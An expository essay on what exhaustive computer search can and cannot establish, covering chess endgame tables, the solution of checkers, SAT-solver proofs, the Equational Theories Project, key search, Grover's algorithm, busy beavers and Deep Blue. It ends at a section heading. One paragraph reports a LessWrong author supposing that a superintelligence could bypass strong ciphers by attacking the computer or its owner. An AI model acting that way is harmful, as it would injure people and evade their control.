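Simon described human rationality as bounded because people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power. He expected them to settle for a good enough solution. According to the more ambitious theory of resource rationality, people use their limited computation about as well as possible, so skipping most options is the best policy once the time and computation needed to consider them are taken into account.

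Trying options in the right order can save people a lot of time. *Arguments for the Effectiveness of Human Problem Solving* (Duris, 2018) starts from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's rule of dividing each candidate's chance of success by the time it takes to test, and trying the candidate with the highest result first. Suppose method A works half the time and takes ten minutes, while method B works a fifth of the time and takes two. The rule puts B first, because 0.2/2 = 0.1 is greater than 0.5/10 = 0.05. Starting with B takes 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 minutes on average, since B fails 80% of the time and A comes next. Starting with A takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 minutes.

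Duris argues that people approximate this rule when they recall similar problems or follow an intuition, but offers no experiment and doubts that they follow it exactly. The rule can justify leaving an unlikely idea until last, but it ranks only the ideas someone has thought of.

There is some evidence that people spend their effort sensibly. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players think longer about positions where more thought is more useful. The maze experiments also support the theory. Researchers testing it can make almost any mistake look reasonable if they decide afterwards how much effort it would have taken to avoid. Ho and colleagues guarded against this by registering their predictions before running the experiments.

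The radiologists had good reason not to look for a gorilla in a lung scan, but that reason wouldn't excuse missing an unexpected disease. The volunteers who stopped at large losses had less excuse. Stopping may save effort in everyday life, where people can't know what lies beyond a loss, but in the experiment they knew the amounts and still stopped when it cost them money. Overlooking removal is even harder to justify as a way to save effort, because a short reminder made people more likely to consider it. However, people who don't know what they have overlooked can't give themselves the right reminder.

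These players had agreed to look for a shorter mate, but they spent much of that effort on the one they had already found. Stopping at the first mate makes sense in a real game, where a player who has a forced mate in five gains nothing by finding one in three. The players also had little reason to suspect a problem. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 86 percent of international masters, 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters. The true figures were 50, 18 and 0 percent. People who underestimate this badly how much a search can miss can't judge well when to stop searching.

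## What has complete enumeration established that people could not?

For more than a century, chess experts were wrong about the ending in which a king and two bishops face a king and knight. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz concluded that the side with the knight could draw by setting up a fortress, a defensive formation that the attacker can't break. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a computer work out the result of every position with these five pieces, and found that the bishops generally win. The longest wins take 66 moves to capture the knight and up to 78 to give checkmate.

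### Working backwards from checkmate

Thompson had built an endgame table, which lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result if both sides play perfectly. Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards.

Take king and queen against king. The lone king needs only ten squares, because rotating or reflecting the board turns every other square into one of those ten. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. If White has the queen, the program then does the following:

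1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. It marks every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
3. It marks every position in which Black can move, but only to marked positions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark.

White can force a win from every marked position, and the number of rounds gives the length of the win. Unmarked positions are draws. In endings that Black can also win, the program also works back from positions where White is checkmated. A capture or a pawn promotion changes the set of pieces, so the program looks up the result in a table it has already built.

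Retrograde analysis is feasible because there are far fewer positions than lines of play. Even if each side had only two legal moves at every turn, a forward search for a 66-move win would involve 2¹³¹ lines, or about 3 × 10³⁹. Many of those lines pass through the same positions, and retrograde analysis has to settle each of the roughly 26 billion five-piece positions only once.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Storage in one common format |
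|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | about 2 petabytes (estimate) |

The tables have been complete up to seven pieces since 2018. Work on eight pieces was still under way in 2026. A partial table from 2025 contains about 1.3 percent of the eight-piece positions, but the chess site Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

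The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In 2021, Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the winning side needs 584 moves to reach a winning capture, a promotion or checkmate. Six-piece tables from 1991 already contained wins of more than 200 moves, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands those moves no better than a beginner does.

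The tables also showed that a queen and bishop win against two rooks, an ending that expert players had thought was a draw. Almost all the composed chess problems based on that ending were therefore unsound.

The tables leave out some of the rules, however. Erik Pogosyants composed a problem in which White wins by castling to give checkmate. The table contains another win, in 33 moves, that he had missed, but not his own solution, because it assumes that nobody can castle. Many tables also leave out the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so some of their wins are draws in a real game. The world chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for six endings, including two bishops against a knight, in 1988, then restored the old limit in 1992.

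The error about the two bishops is some evidence of a human blind spot, since capable players accepted it for over 130 years. But the winning method is very long, and players may have just lacked the time to find it. The table shows that they were wrong, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Solving checkers without visiting every position

Checkers on an 8 by 8 board has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for a complete table. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta nonetheless announced that they had solved the game, which is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

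The proof that checkers is a draw first required tables of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. A search then worked forward from the start of the game, where there are 24 pieces, until the lines it needed reached the tables. The proof had to show that each side could avoid losing. As with alpha-beta pruning, this takes only one good enough move for that side at each turn, so the proof can ignore most of the alternatives. It required examining about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the game's positions.

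The team used a strong checkers program, Chinook, to estimate which positions were probably draws and decide what to work on next. These estimates were heuristic, but the finished proof didn't depend on them, so a bad estimate could only waste time. Even with this guidance, dozens of computers worked on the problem, on and off, from 1989.

Strong players already believed that checkers was a draw, because most games between the best of them ended that way, and the computation proved it. The proof doesn't give the best move in every position, because it leaves out positions that arise only after a mistake.

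### Colouring the numbers up to 7,825

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers in which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The best earlier result was a colouring of the numbers up to 7,664. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, so the whole numbers cannot all be coloured this way.

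There are 2⁷⁸²⁵, or roughly 10²³⁵⁵, ways to colour the first 7,825 numbers red or blue. The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Here, each variable represents a number, and "true" means red and "false" means blue. Each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue.

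The researchers then simplified the problem. The number 4 belongs only to the triple 3, 4 and 5, so the program can drop that triple and colour 4 last, making sure the three numbers don't all match. Dropping a triple may leave another number in only one triple, so the program repeats this until no such triples remain. This cut the problem from 9,472 triples to 7,336, and from 6,494 numbers to 3,745.

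The problem is also symmetric, because swapping red and blue throughout turns any valid colouring into another valid one. The solver can therefore fix the colour of one number without affecting whether a valid colouring exists. The researchers chose 2,520, which appears in the most triples. Fixing its colour halves the number of colourings, a small reduction compared with what the solver achieves by reasoning about the rest.

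If 15 and 20 are both red, 25 must be blue, because the three numbers form a triple. If 60 is also blue, the triple 25, 60 and 65 forces 65 to be red. When a chain like this forces some number to be both red and blue, the solver can rule out every colouring that starts with the same choices, whatever the colours of the thousands of numbers it hasn't yet coloured. It can also work out which choices caused the contradiction and add a condition that forbids that combination.

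One program split the problem into a million cases, each with different colours for certain numbers, and then split those into billions of smaller ones. It used heuristics to choose numbers whose colours would simplify the rest of the problem. A second program then solved the small cases. This method, called cube-and-conquer, took about two days on 800 processor cores, or more than four years on a single core. Together, the cases covered all of the roughly 10¹¹²⁷ colourings of the 3,745 remaining numbers.

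Anyone can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second, but a bug could make a solver wrongly report that none exists up to 7,825. The solver therefore recorded each step in the 200-terabyte proof. Each step adds or deletes a condition, and a separate program checks that no step could make a solvable problem unsolvable. The last step adds a condition that nothing can satisfy, so if every step passes this check, the original problem had no solution. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild and check the full proof.

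### 22 million questions about algebra

Most of the questions above concern finite spaces, but exhaustive methods can also answer questions about infinitely many objects. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration of more than 50 people who investigated which simple laws of algebra imply which others. The project began in September 2024 and answered its main question in April 2025.

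The laws apply to magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. One law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means that order doesn't matter. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and examined, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, and the answer is yes for about 37 percent of them.

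A single magma can disprove many implications. Suppose the elements are 0 and 1, and x ◇ y is always x. This magma satisfies the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), because both sides equal x. But it isn't commutative, because 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1, so the associative law doesn't imply the commutative law. A magma that satisfies 1,000 of the laws and fails the other 3,694 disproves 3,694,000 implications.

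The project's programs tried all 4.3 billion operations on sets of two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. 524 of these operations were enough to disprove 13,632,566 implications. The paper reports this as 96.3 percent of the false implications, but its totals give 98.4 percent.

A five-element set has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible operations, too many to test. Random samples didn't help much because random operations obey few laws. The participants did better by searching smaller families of operations that they had reason to think would be useful. In one example, the elements are the numbers 0 to 10, and x ◇ y is the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. There are about 10¹²⁶ operations on 11 elements, but only 121 have the form ax + by. A program can quickly test all 121, but a person first has to think of searching that family.

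Automated theorem provers, which search for a chain of valid steps from assumptions to a conclusion, handled most of the true implications. Direct proofs of 10,657 implications were enough to establish all 8.2 million, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the operation in both laws of a true implication gives another true implication. The participants used the proof assistant Lean, which checks formal proofs, to verify these proofs and 586,925 disproofs. Programs outside Lean worked out the rest.

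According to Bolan and colleagues, perhaps two dozen disproofs each needed its own delicate construction. That is fewer than two in every million false implications, or about one in 24,000 of the disproofs checked directly in Lean. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. People contributed more than these figures show, because they also invented the families of magmas that the programs searched.

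At least 820 of the false implications hold in every finite magma and fail only in infinite ones. A function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element can't reach any element twice, but on an infinite set a function can do both, and an implication may depend on this difference. Someone could test all the finite magmas, one size after another, without ever finding a counterexample to these implications.

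*Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) has since reused the project's tools to study what these laws imply when the operation is also associative. It includes Lean proofs of the true implications, but does not yet include Lean proofs that the others are false.

### Proof of absence

The most distinctive results of these searches are proofs that something does not exist. A person with good intuition might have found a colouring up to 7,824 before a machine did, but a century of failed attempts to reach 7,825 would only have suggested that no such colouring exists. The endgame tables likewise prove that neither side can force a win in the positions listed as draws.

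People can prove by reasoning that something doesn't exist, as the pigeonhole example showed. Exhaustive search can also prove this in cases where nobody knows a short argument. Engineers use SAT solvers this way to verify hardware designs, for instance by showing that a circuit can't reach a faulty state.

The Equational Theories Project shows that extending such a result beyond the space searched can lead to errors. After the programs had tried every magma with up to four elements, about 8.4 million implications still had no counterexample. By the project's counts, 222,791 of these were false, so someone who assumed they were all true would have been wrong about 3 percent of the time.

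A mistake in stating the problem can also invalidate the result. If someone had accidentally added a condition to the colouring problem, the solver might have correctly proved that no colouring met all the conditions, even though one solved the original problem. Bolan and colleagues similarly warn that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

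### Can people learn from the results?

The evidence from chess is mixed. In 1977, Thompson used a table for king and queen against king and rook to defend against the grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne, playing the queen's side, started from a position he could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to win within 50. After a couple of weeks of study he tried again and won on the 50th move, which was still much slower than necessary.

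The artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie later worked with John Roycroft, an expert on chess endings, to see whether Roycroft could master two bishops against a knight with help from Thompson's table. Roycroft studied the ending at length but didn't learn to play it reliably. Michie argued that people would need such tables turned into rules short enough to remember. Roycroft's difficulty shows that a table can contain every answer without giving people a method they can follow, though one expert's trouble with one ending doesn't show that people can't learn it. Other specialists have had more success drawing lessons from tables. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books on endings based on detailed analysis of the tables.

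People have also learned from machine results in algebra. In the Equational Theories Project, computers had produced every known proof that one law holds only in magmas with a single element. The participants reworked one of those proofs into a form people could read. They also noticed that all the finite magmas they found that satisfy another law had either n² or 2n² elements, for some whole number n, though they have not proved that this is always true.

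People have learned much less from the colouring result. Heule and colleagues say that, to a human reader, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information". The proof gives no general reason why the limit is 7,824, and it doesn't settle what happens with three colours. The researchers only conjecture that every number of colours has a limit. Heule and Kullmann have also suggested that the two-colour result may have no proof short enough for a person to survey, but nobody has shown this.

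### Does brute force settle only simple statements?

Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that these successes are special cases. In their view, the computer methods that have settled open questions are refined forms of brute force, which works only on statements of low logical complexity. A statement's logical complexity depends on how it combines "there is" and "for every" when these range over infinitely many numbers.

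| Form of statement | Example | What testing numbers one by one can do |
|---|---|---|
| There is a number with a property that a program can check | There is a limit beyond which no red-blue colouring works | Prove the statement if it is true |
| Every number has such a property | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | Disprove the statement if it is false |
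| For every number, there is another with such a property | There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 | Neither |

The colouring problem belongs in the top row because a program can check each limit in finite time. If colourings had existed for every limit, a program that tried larger and larger limits would have run forever. Many famous open problems belong in the lower rows, so Dean and Naibo expect them to be hard to solve by brute force. Writing in August 2024, before the AI results of the following two years, they knew of no high-profile open problem whose resolution could reasonably be credited to computers.

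Their classification correctly describes what a search through numbers can establish. But a program can also search through proofs, as the British Museum algorithm does. A proof is a finite object that a program can check, so "there is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" belongs in the top row, even though the conjecture doesn't. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this, but doubt searching for proofs will help much, because long-standing problems have usually required new concepts or methods from unrelated fields.

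The Equational Theories Project shows that proof search can work on a large scale. Each of the 8.2 million true implications is a claim about infinitely many magmas, yet automated provers could find a set of proofs from which they all follow. But the laws were simple, and no program can decide every question of this kind.

People can also reduce an infinite problem to a finite one. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and had a computer check them. Dean and Naibo don't count this as a computer settling the problem, because people devised the overall strategy. That is a fair point about credit, but exhaustive search can still help to prove more complex statements once someone finds the right reduction.

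The Robbins problem was solved by combining human reasoning with machine search. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker proved by hand that they were enough if one further condition could be derived from them. In 1996, William McCune's theorem prover found the derivation after eight days and about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations. McCune had first spent weeks on failed runs with other settings. The final derivation was only 13 lines long, so a person could easily read it.

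A statement's logical form is also a poor guide to how hard it is. As of December 2025, the only question the Equational Theories Project had left about finite magmas, apart from its mirror image, was whether every finite magma that obeys law 677 also obeys law 255. The participants suspect that some finite magma obeys 677 but breaks 255. If they are right, a program that tried every finite magma in order of size would eventually find one. Their claim has the simplest form in the table, but nobody knows how large the magma would have to be, and none of the project's methods has found one.

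## Where does the number of possibilities stop exhaustive search?

The Equational Theories Project's programs could test every operation on four elements but not on five. There are about 70 million times as many operations on five elements, and testing them all at the same speed would have taken about 1.3 million years. This is a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of choices. It makes some searches too large for any computer that could exist. In other problems, a short rule or a clever proof makes the number of possibilities almost irrelevant.

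### Guessing a secret key

Someone who wants to read an encrypted message can try every possible key. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys. The table shows how long a machine would need if it tried 10¹² keys a second.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
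| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

A billion of these machines would need about 11 billion years to search for the 128-bit key, which is close to the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time, because ten more bits multiply the number of possible keys by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

These times assume that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. One exists for the German army's Enigma machine, which used three rotors chosen from five and up to ten cables that swapped pairs of letters. The rotor order, starting positions and ten cables alone allow about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, which would take five years to try at 10¹² a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra guessed that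 one unsolved message contained the place name Rosenow twice. It then wrote a program to find the settings that fitted this guess. Designers of modern ciphers try to make sure that knowing part of a message doesn't narrow down the key.

### Every possible game of chess

Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. He assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. By coincidence, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the matter in the universe could have performed the same number of operations since the Big Bang.

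Lloyd started from a result in quantum mechanics that a system can perform at most about 6 × 10³³ operations a second for each joule of energy it has. He estimated the mass within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang, converted it to energy, and multiplied the resulting speed by the age of the universe. This gave a limit of about 10¹²⁰ operations, on about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory. For comparison, he estimated that all the world's computers performed no more than 10³¹ operations over two years in the early 2000s.

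A computer made of all that matter could therefore have spent about one operation on each game. But a program can work through positions instead of games, as programs do when they build endgame tables. After five moves by each side, there are about 69 trillion games but only 85 billion positions. Chess has roughly 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, about 10³⁰ times as many as the seven-piece endgame tables contain.

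A proof for chess could skip most of these positions too. If it needed only one position in five million, as the checkers proof did, it would involve about 10³⁸ positions and take 3 × 10¹⁸ years at 10¹² positions a second. Nobody knows how small a proof for chess could be, but it would require examining far fewer positions than there are possible games.

### How much a quantum computer could help

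Some searches offer no shortcuts of this kind. *The Space Just Above One Clean Qubit* (2024) defines unstructured search as finding the only n-bit string for which a function outputs 1 instead of 0. The searcher can only try strings and check the function's output. With N = 2ⁿ strings, an ordinary computer has to try about half of them on average. In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that evaluates the function only about √N times.

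A quantum computer can hold all N strings at once, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the computer produces just one string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, this is no better than guessing at random. Grover's algorithm therefore raises the amplitude of the right string before the measurement, by repeating two steps:

1. It applies the function in a way that reverses the sign of the right string's amplitude.
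2. It replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

With four strings, each amplitude starts at ½. Step 1 changes the right string's amplitude to −½, which makes the average ¼. Step 2 then changes the wrong strings' amplitudes to ½ − ½ = 0 and the right string's to ½ + ½ = 1, so a measurement will certainly find the right string after a single use of the function. When the number of strings, N, is large, each early round adds only about 2/√N to the right string's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N.

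*Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* (2008) concludes that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's on this problem, because Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved a lower limit that also grows with √N. The four reached their result before Grover published his, since *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* (2017) dates an early manuscript to December 1994.

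The main idea is to compare two runs of the same program, one where the function gives 0 for every string and one where it gives 1 for a particular string x. Each use of the function can increase the difference between the runs by at most about twice the amplitude on x. The squares of all N amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical string has an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. After q uses, the runs therefore differ by at most about 2q/√N for a typical x, and the program can't reliably distinguish them until q is comparable to √N.

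Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ tries to find a 128-bit key. A quantum computer making 10¹² tries a second would finish in about seven months. Using a 256-bit key instead would undo this advantage. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search, because a million quantum computers dividing the keys among them would finish only a thousand times sooner.

### What researchers believe about the worst case

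The square-root limit applies when a program can learn about candidates only by testing them. A SAT solver can also reason from the conditions a solution must satisfy, as in the colouring problem. Nobody has proved how much this can help in the worst case.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. SAT is an example. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters even for small problems. When the length n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

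Much research on algorithms relied on a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis states that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis.

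*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 raised to a constant times n log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. The companies published Lean versions of their proofs, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, but other researchers had not independently verified them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, told AFP that they were helping to organise a review (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers more cautiously to preprints that "claim to refute" it.

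Even if the proofs are correct, nobody will be able to use these algorithms. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint he wrote with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before the algorithms beat existing methods. For general 3-SAT, his improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same grid-based plan could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, or 10¹⁸⁰⁶. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe can hold only 10⁹⁰ bits, so nobody could write down such a problem.

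Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that no algorithm can solve every SAT problem of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't save enough steps to contradict it. They show that slightly weaker forms of many earlier results about hard problems still follow from this hypothesis. P ≠ NP also remains possible, because the new algorithms are far from polynomial.

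### Large numbers and easy problems

A problem can be easy even when it has a huge number of possibilities. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel (2006) points out that even moderately sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet players can win them with a very simple rule. Suppose a game of nim starts with 50 piles of 999 matches, and the player who takes the last match wins. Each pile can have anything from 0 to 999 matches left, so there are 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, positions. The second player can ignore nearly all of them by grouping the piles in pairs and copying each of the first player's moves in the other pile of the pair. The second player can then always reply, and so takes the last match.

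Fraenkel doubts that chess has an equally simple rule, because researchers have proved that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. Any method that plays perfectly on boards of every size must therefore take an exponentially growing number of steps in the worst case. This is proven, unlike the conjecture that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time. But it only describes how the number of steps grows with the board, so it doesn't rule out a simple rule for the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

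*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. NP-hardness concerns methods that solve every case of a problem, while an AI may need to solve only one. That case may have a regularity the AI can exploit, an approximate answer may be good enough, or the AI may find a way to avoid the problem. The colouring problem supports the first possibility, because a SAT solver finished it in two days even though it was a large 3-SAT problem.

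Structure can also reduce the work that researchers expect in the worst case. One NP-hard problem is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Brunner and colleagues show that if the network can be drawn flat without any links crossing, the Satisfiability Hypothesis no longer rules out algorithms that take about 2^√n steps for n points. For 10,000 points, that reduces the exponent from 10,000 to 100.

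Commenters on the LessWrong post were less confident. One objected that errors from approximate solutions accumulate. Another suggested that intelligence eventually comes down to trying possibilities, so combinatorial explosion could limit it. The post's author replied that people design engines and processors without trying vast numbers of designs, although evolution never produced either in billions of years. The author expected some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence but doubted that this would protect anyone, because the AI could attack the computer or its owner instead.

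The post goes too far in saying that complexity theory has no practical relevance. People rely every day on particular cryptographic keys being hard to find, and the square-root limit means that even a quantum computer can't find them quickly by testing alone. But someone who argues that an AI can't do a task because it is NP-hard still has to show that the cases the AI will face are hard and that the task requires an exact answer.

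### The busy beaver problem

Some small programs are difficult to understand even when a computer can list all of them. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a game that makes it possible to measure where this difficulty begins. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. In Radó's game the symbols are 0 and 1, and every square starts at 0. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and current symbol. Each instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches an instruction its designer left blank.

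The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program.

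Radó wrote in 1963 that finding S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present". In 1990, Allen Brady, who had by then found S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

A five-state machine has ten instructions. Each can be blank or take one of 20 forms (two symbols, two directions and five next states), so there are 21¹⁰, or 16.7 trillion, possible machines. The program starts with all the instructions blank and fills one in only when the machine reaches it. If the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will repeat it forever. The other nine instructions don't matter, so the program can skip 794 billion machines at once. It also ignores machines that differ only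 in the names of their states. Together, these sound pruning methods reduced the total to 181,385,789.

Running the remaining machines can identify those that halt, but not those that never will. The collaborators therefore wrote "deciders", programs that detect particular kinds of endless behaviour and return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Many deciders look for a pattern that fits the machine's starting configuration. If every step preserves the pattern, and no configuration that fits it is a halting configuration, the machine runs forever.

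Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. At 10¹² steps a second, reaching that point would take more than 10³² years, but people proved what the machine does without running it that far. The final proof is written in Coq, a proof assistant, and takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores.

Six-state machines are much harder. S(6) is larger than 2↑↑↑5, a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of just five twos is already about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, so no computer could run the longest-lasting machine to the end. Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 undecided machines in 2025, and bbchallenge's wiki lists 608 as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines only once.

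One of these machines, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 or an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers behave like coin tosses, the chance of halting is about 10^(−224,394,395), but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts. Running it longer would settle the question only if it halted. The problem also resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have long failed to prove.

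AI systems have made some progress on these machines. *At the Limits of Computability*, a 2026 paper on AI and the busy beaver problem, explains how a single arithmetic rule can replace many of a machine's steps. A system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge found such rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, according to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). The rules describe exactly what the machines do, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts.

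Larger machines can encode famous problems. A machine with 25 states checks the even numbers one after another and halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so finding S(25) is at least as hard as settling that conjecture. A machine with 748 states halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that, if those axioms are consistent, neither a person nor an AI can use them to prove the value of S(748), however many possibilities the AI examines.

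## Do the strongest game programs win by examining everything?

No computer can examine every possible chess position, so the programs that beat world champions must win some other way. Even so, many people attributed the first of these victories to the sheer number of positions the computer examined.

In February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. An essay in Time paraphrased Kasparov as saying that quantity had become quality. His own account, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, is more mixed. Deep Blue had pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He writes that he might have made the same sacrifice himself, because it broke up Black's pawns and opened the board, but he thought no computer could see such long-term benefits. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to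 find that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its count the move sacrificed nothing.

Kasparov won the match 4–2 by steering towards positions that gave Deep Blue nothing concrete to calculate. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue couldn't relate the new position to similar ones in its database, so it started calculating and failed to find a good plan. Kasparov called its intelligence "inefficient, inflexible" and thought he had a few years left. He lost the rematch 15 months later, by 3½ to 2½.

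### What Deep Blue examined

The version of Deep Blue that played the rematch had 480 chess chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that in three minutes it searched about 12 turns deep on average, or six moves by each side. With 35 moves available at every turn, a search that deep has about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ final positions. Even at 200 million a second, Deep Blue could visit only 36 billion positions in three minutes, or about one in 94 million. It could still reach that depth because it used alpha-beta pruning, which with perfect move ordering needs to visit only 3.7 billion of the final positions.

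Deep Blue searched some lines much further, such as those in which one reply was clearly better than all the others. It scored the position at the end of each line using an evaluator with about 8,000 features, which its designers built largely by hand with advice from grandmasters. It also had a library of opening moves. In the last game of the rematch, it gave up a knight for a pawn on its eighth move because its team had put that move in the library.

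Deep Blue therefore searched as thoroughly as a Type A program for about six moves by each side, and relied on human chess knowledge beyond that. Within those six or so moves, search could replace judgement, as it did with the pawn in 1996.

### How AlphaZero won with fewer positions

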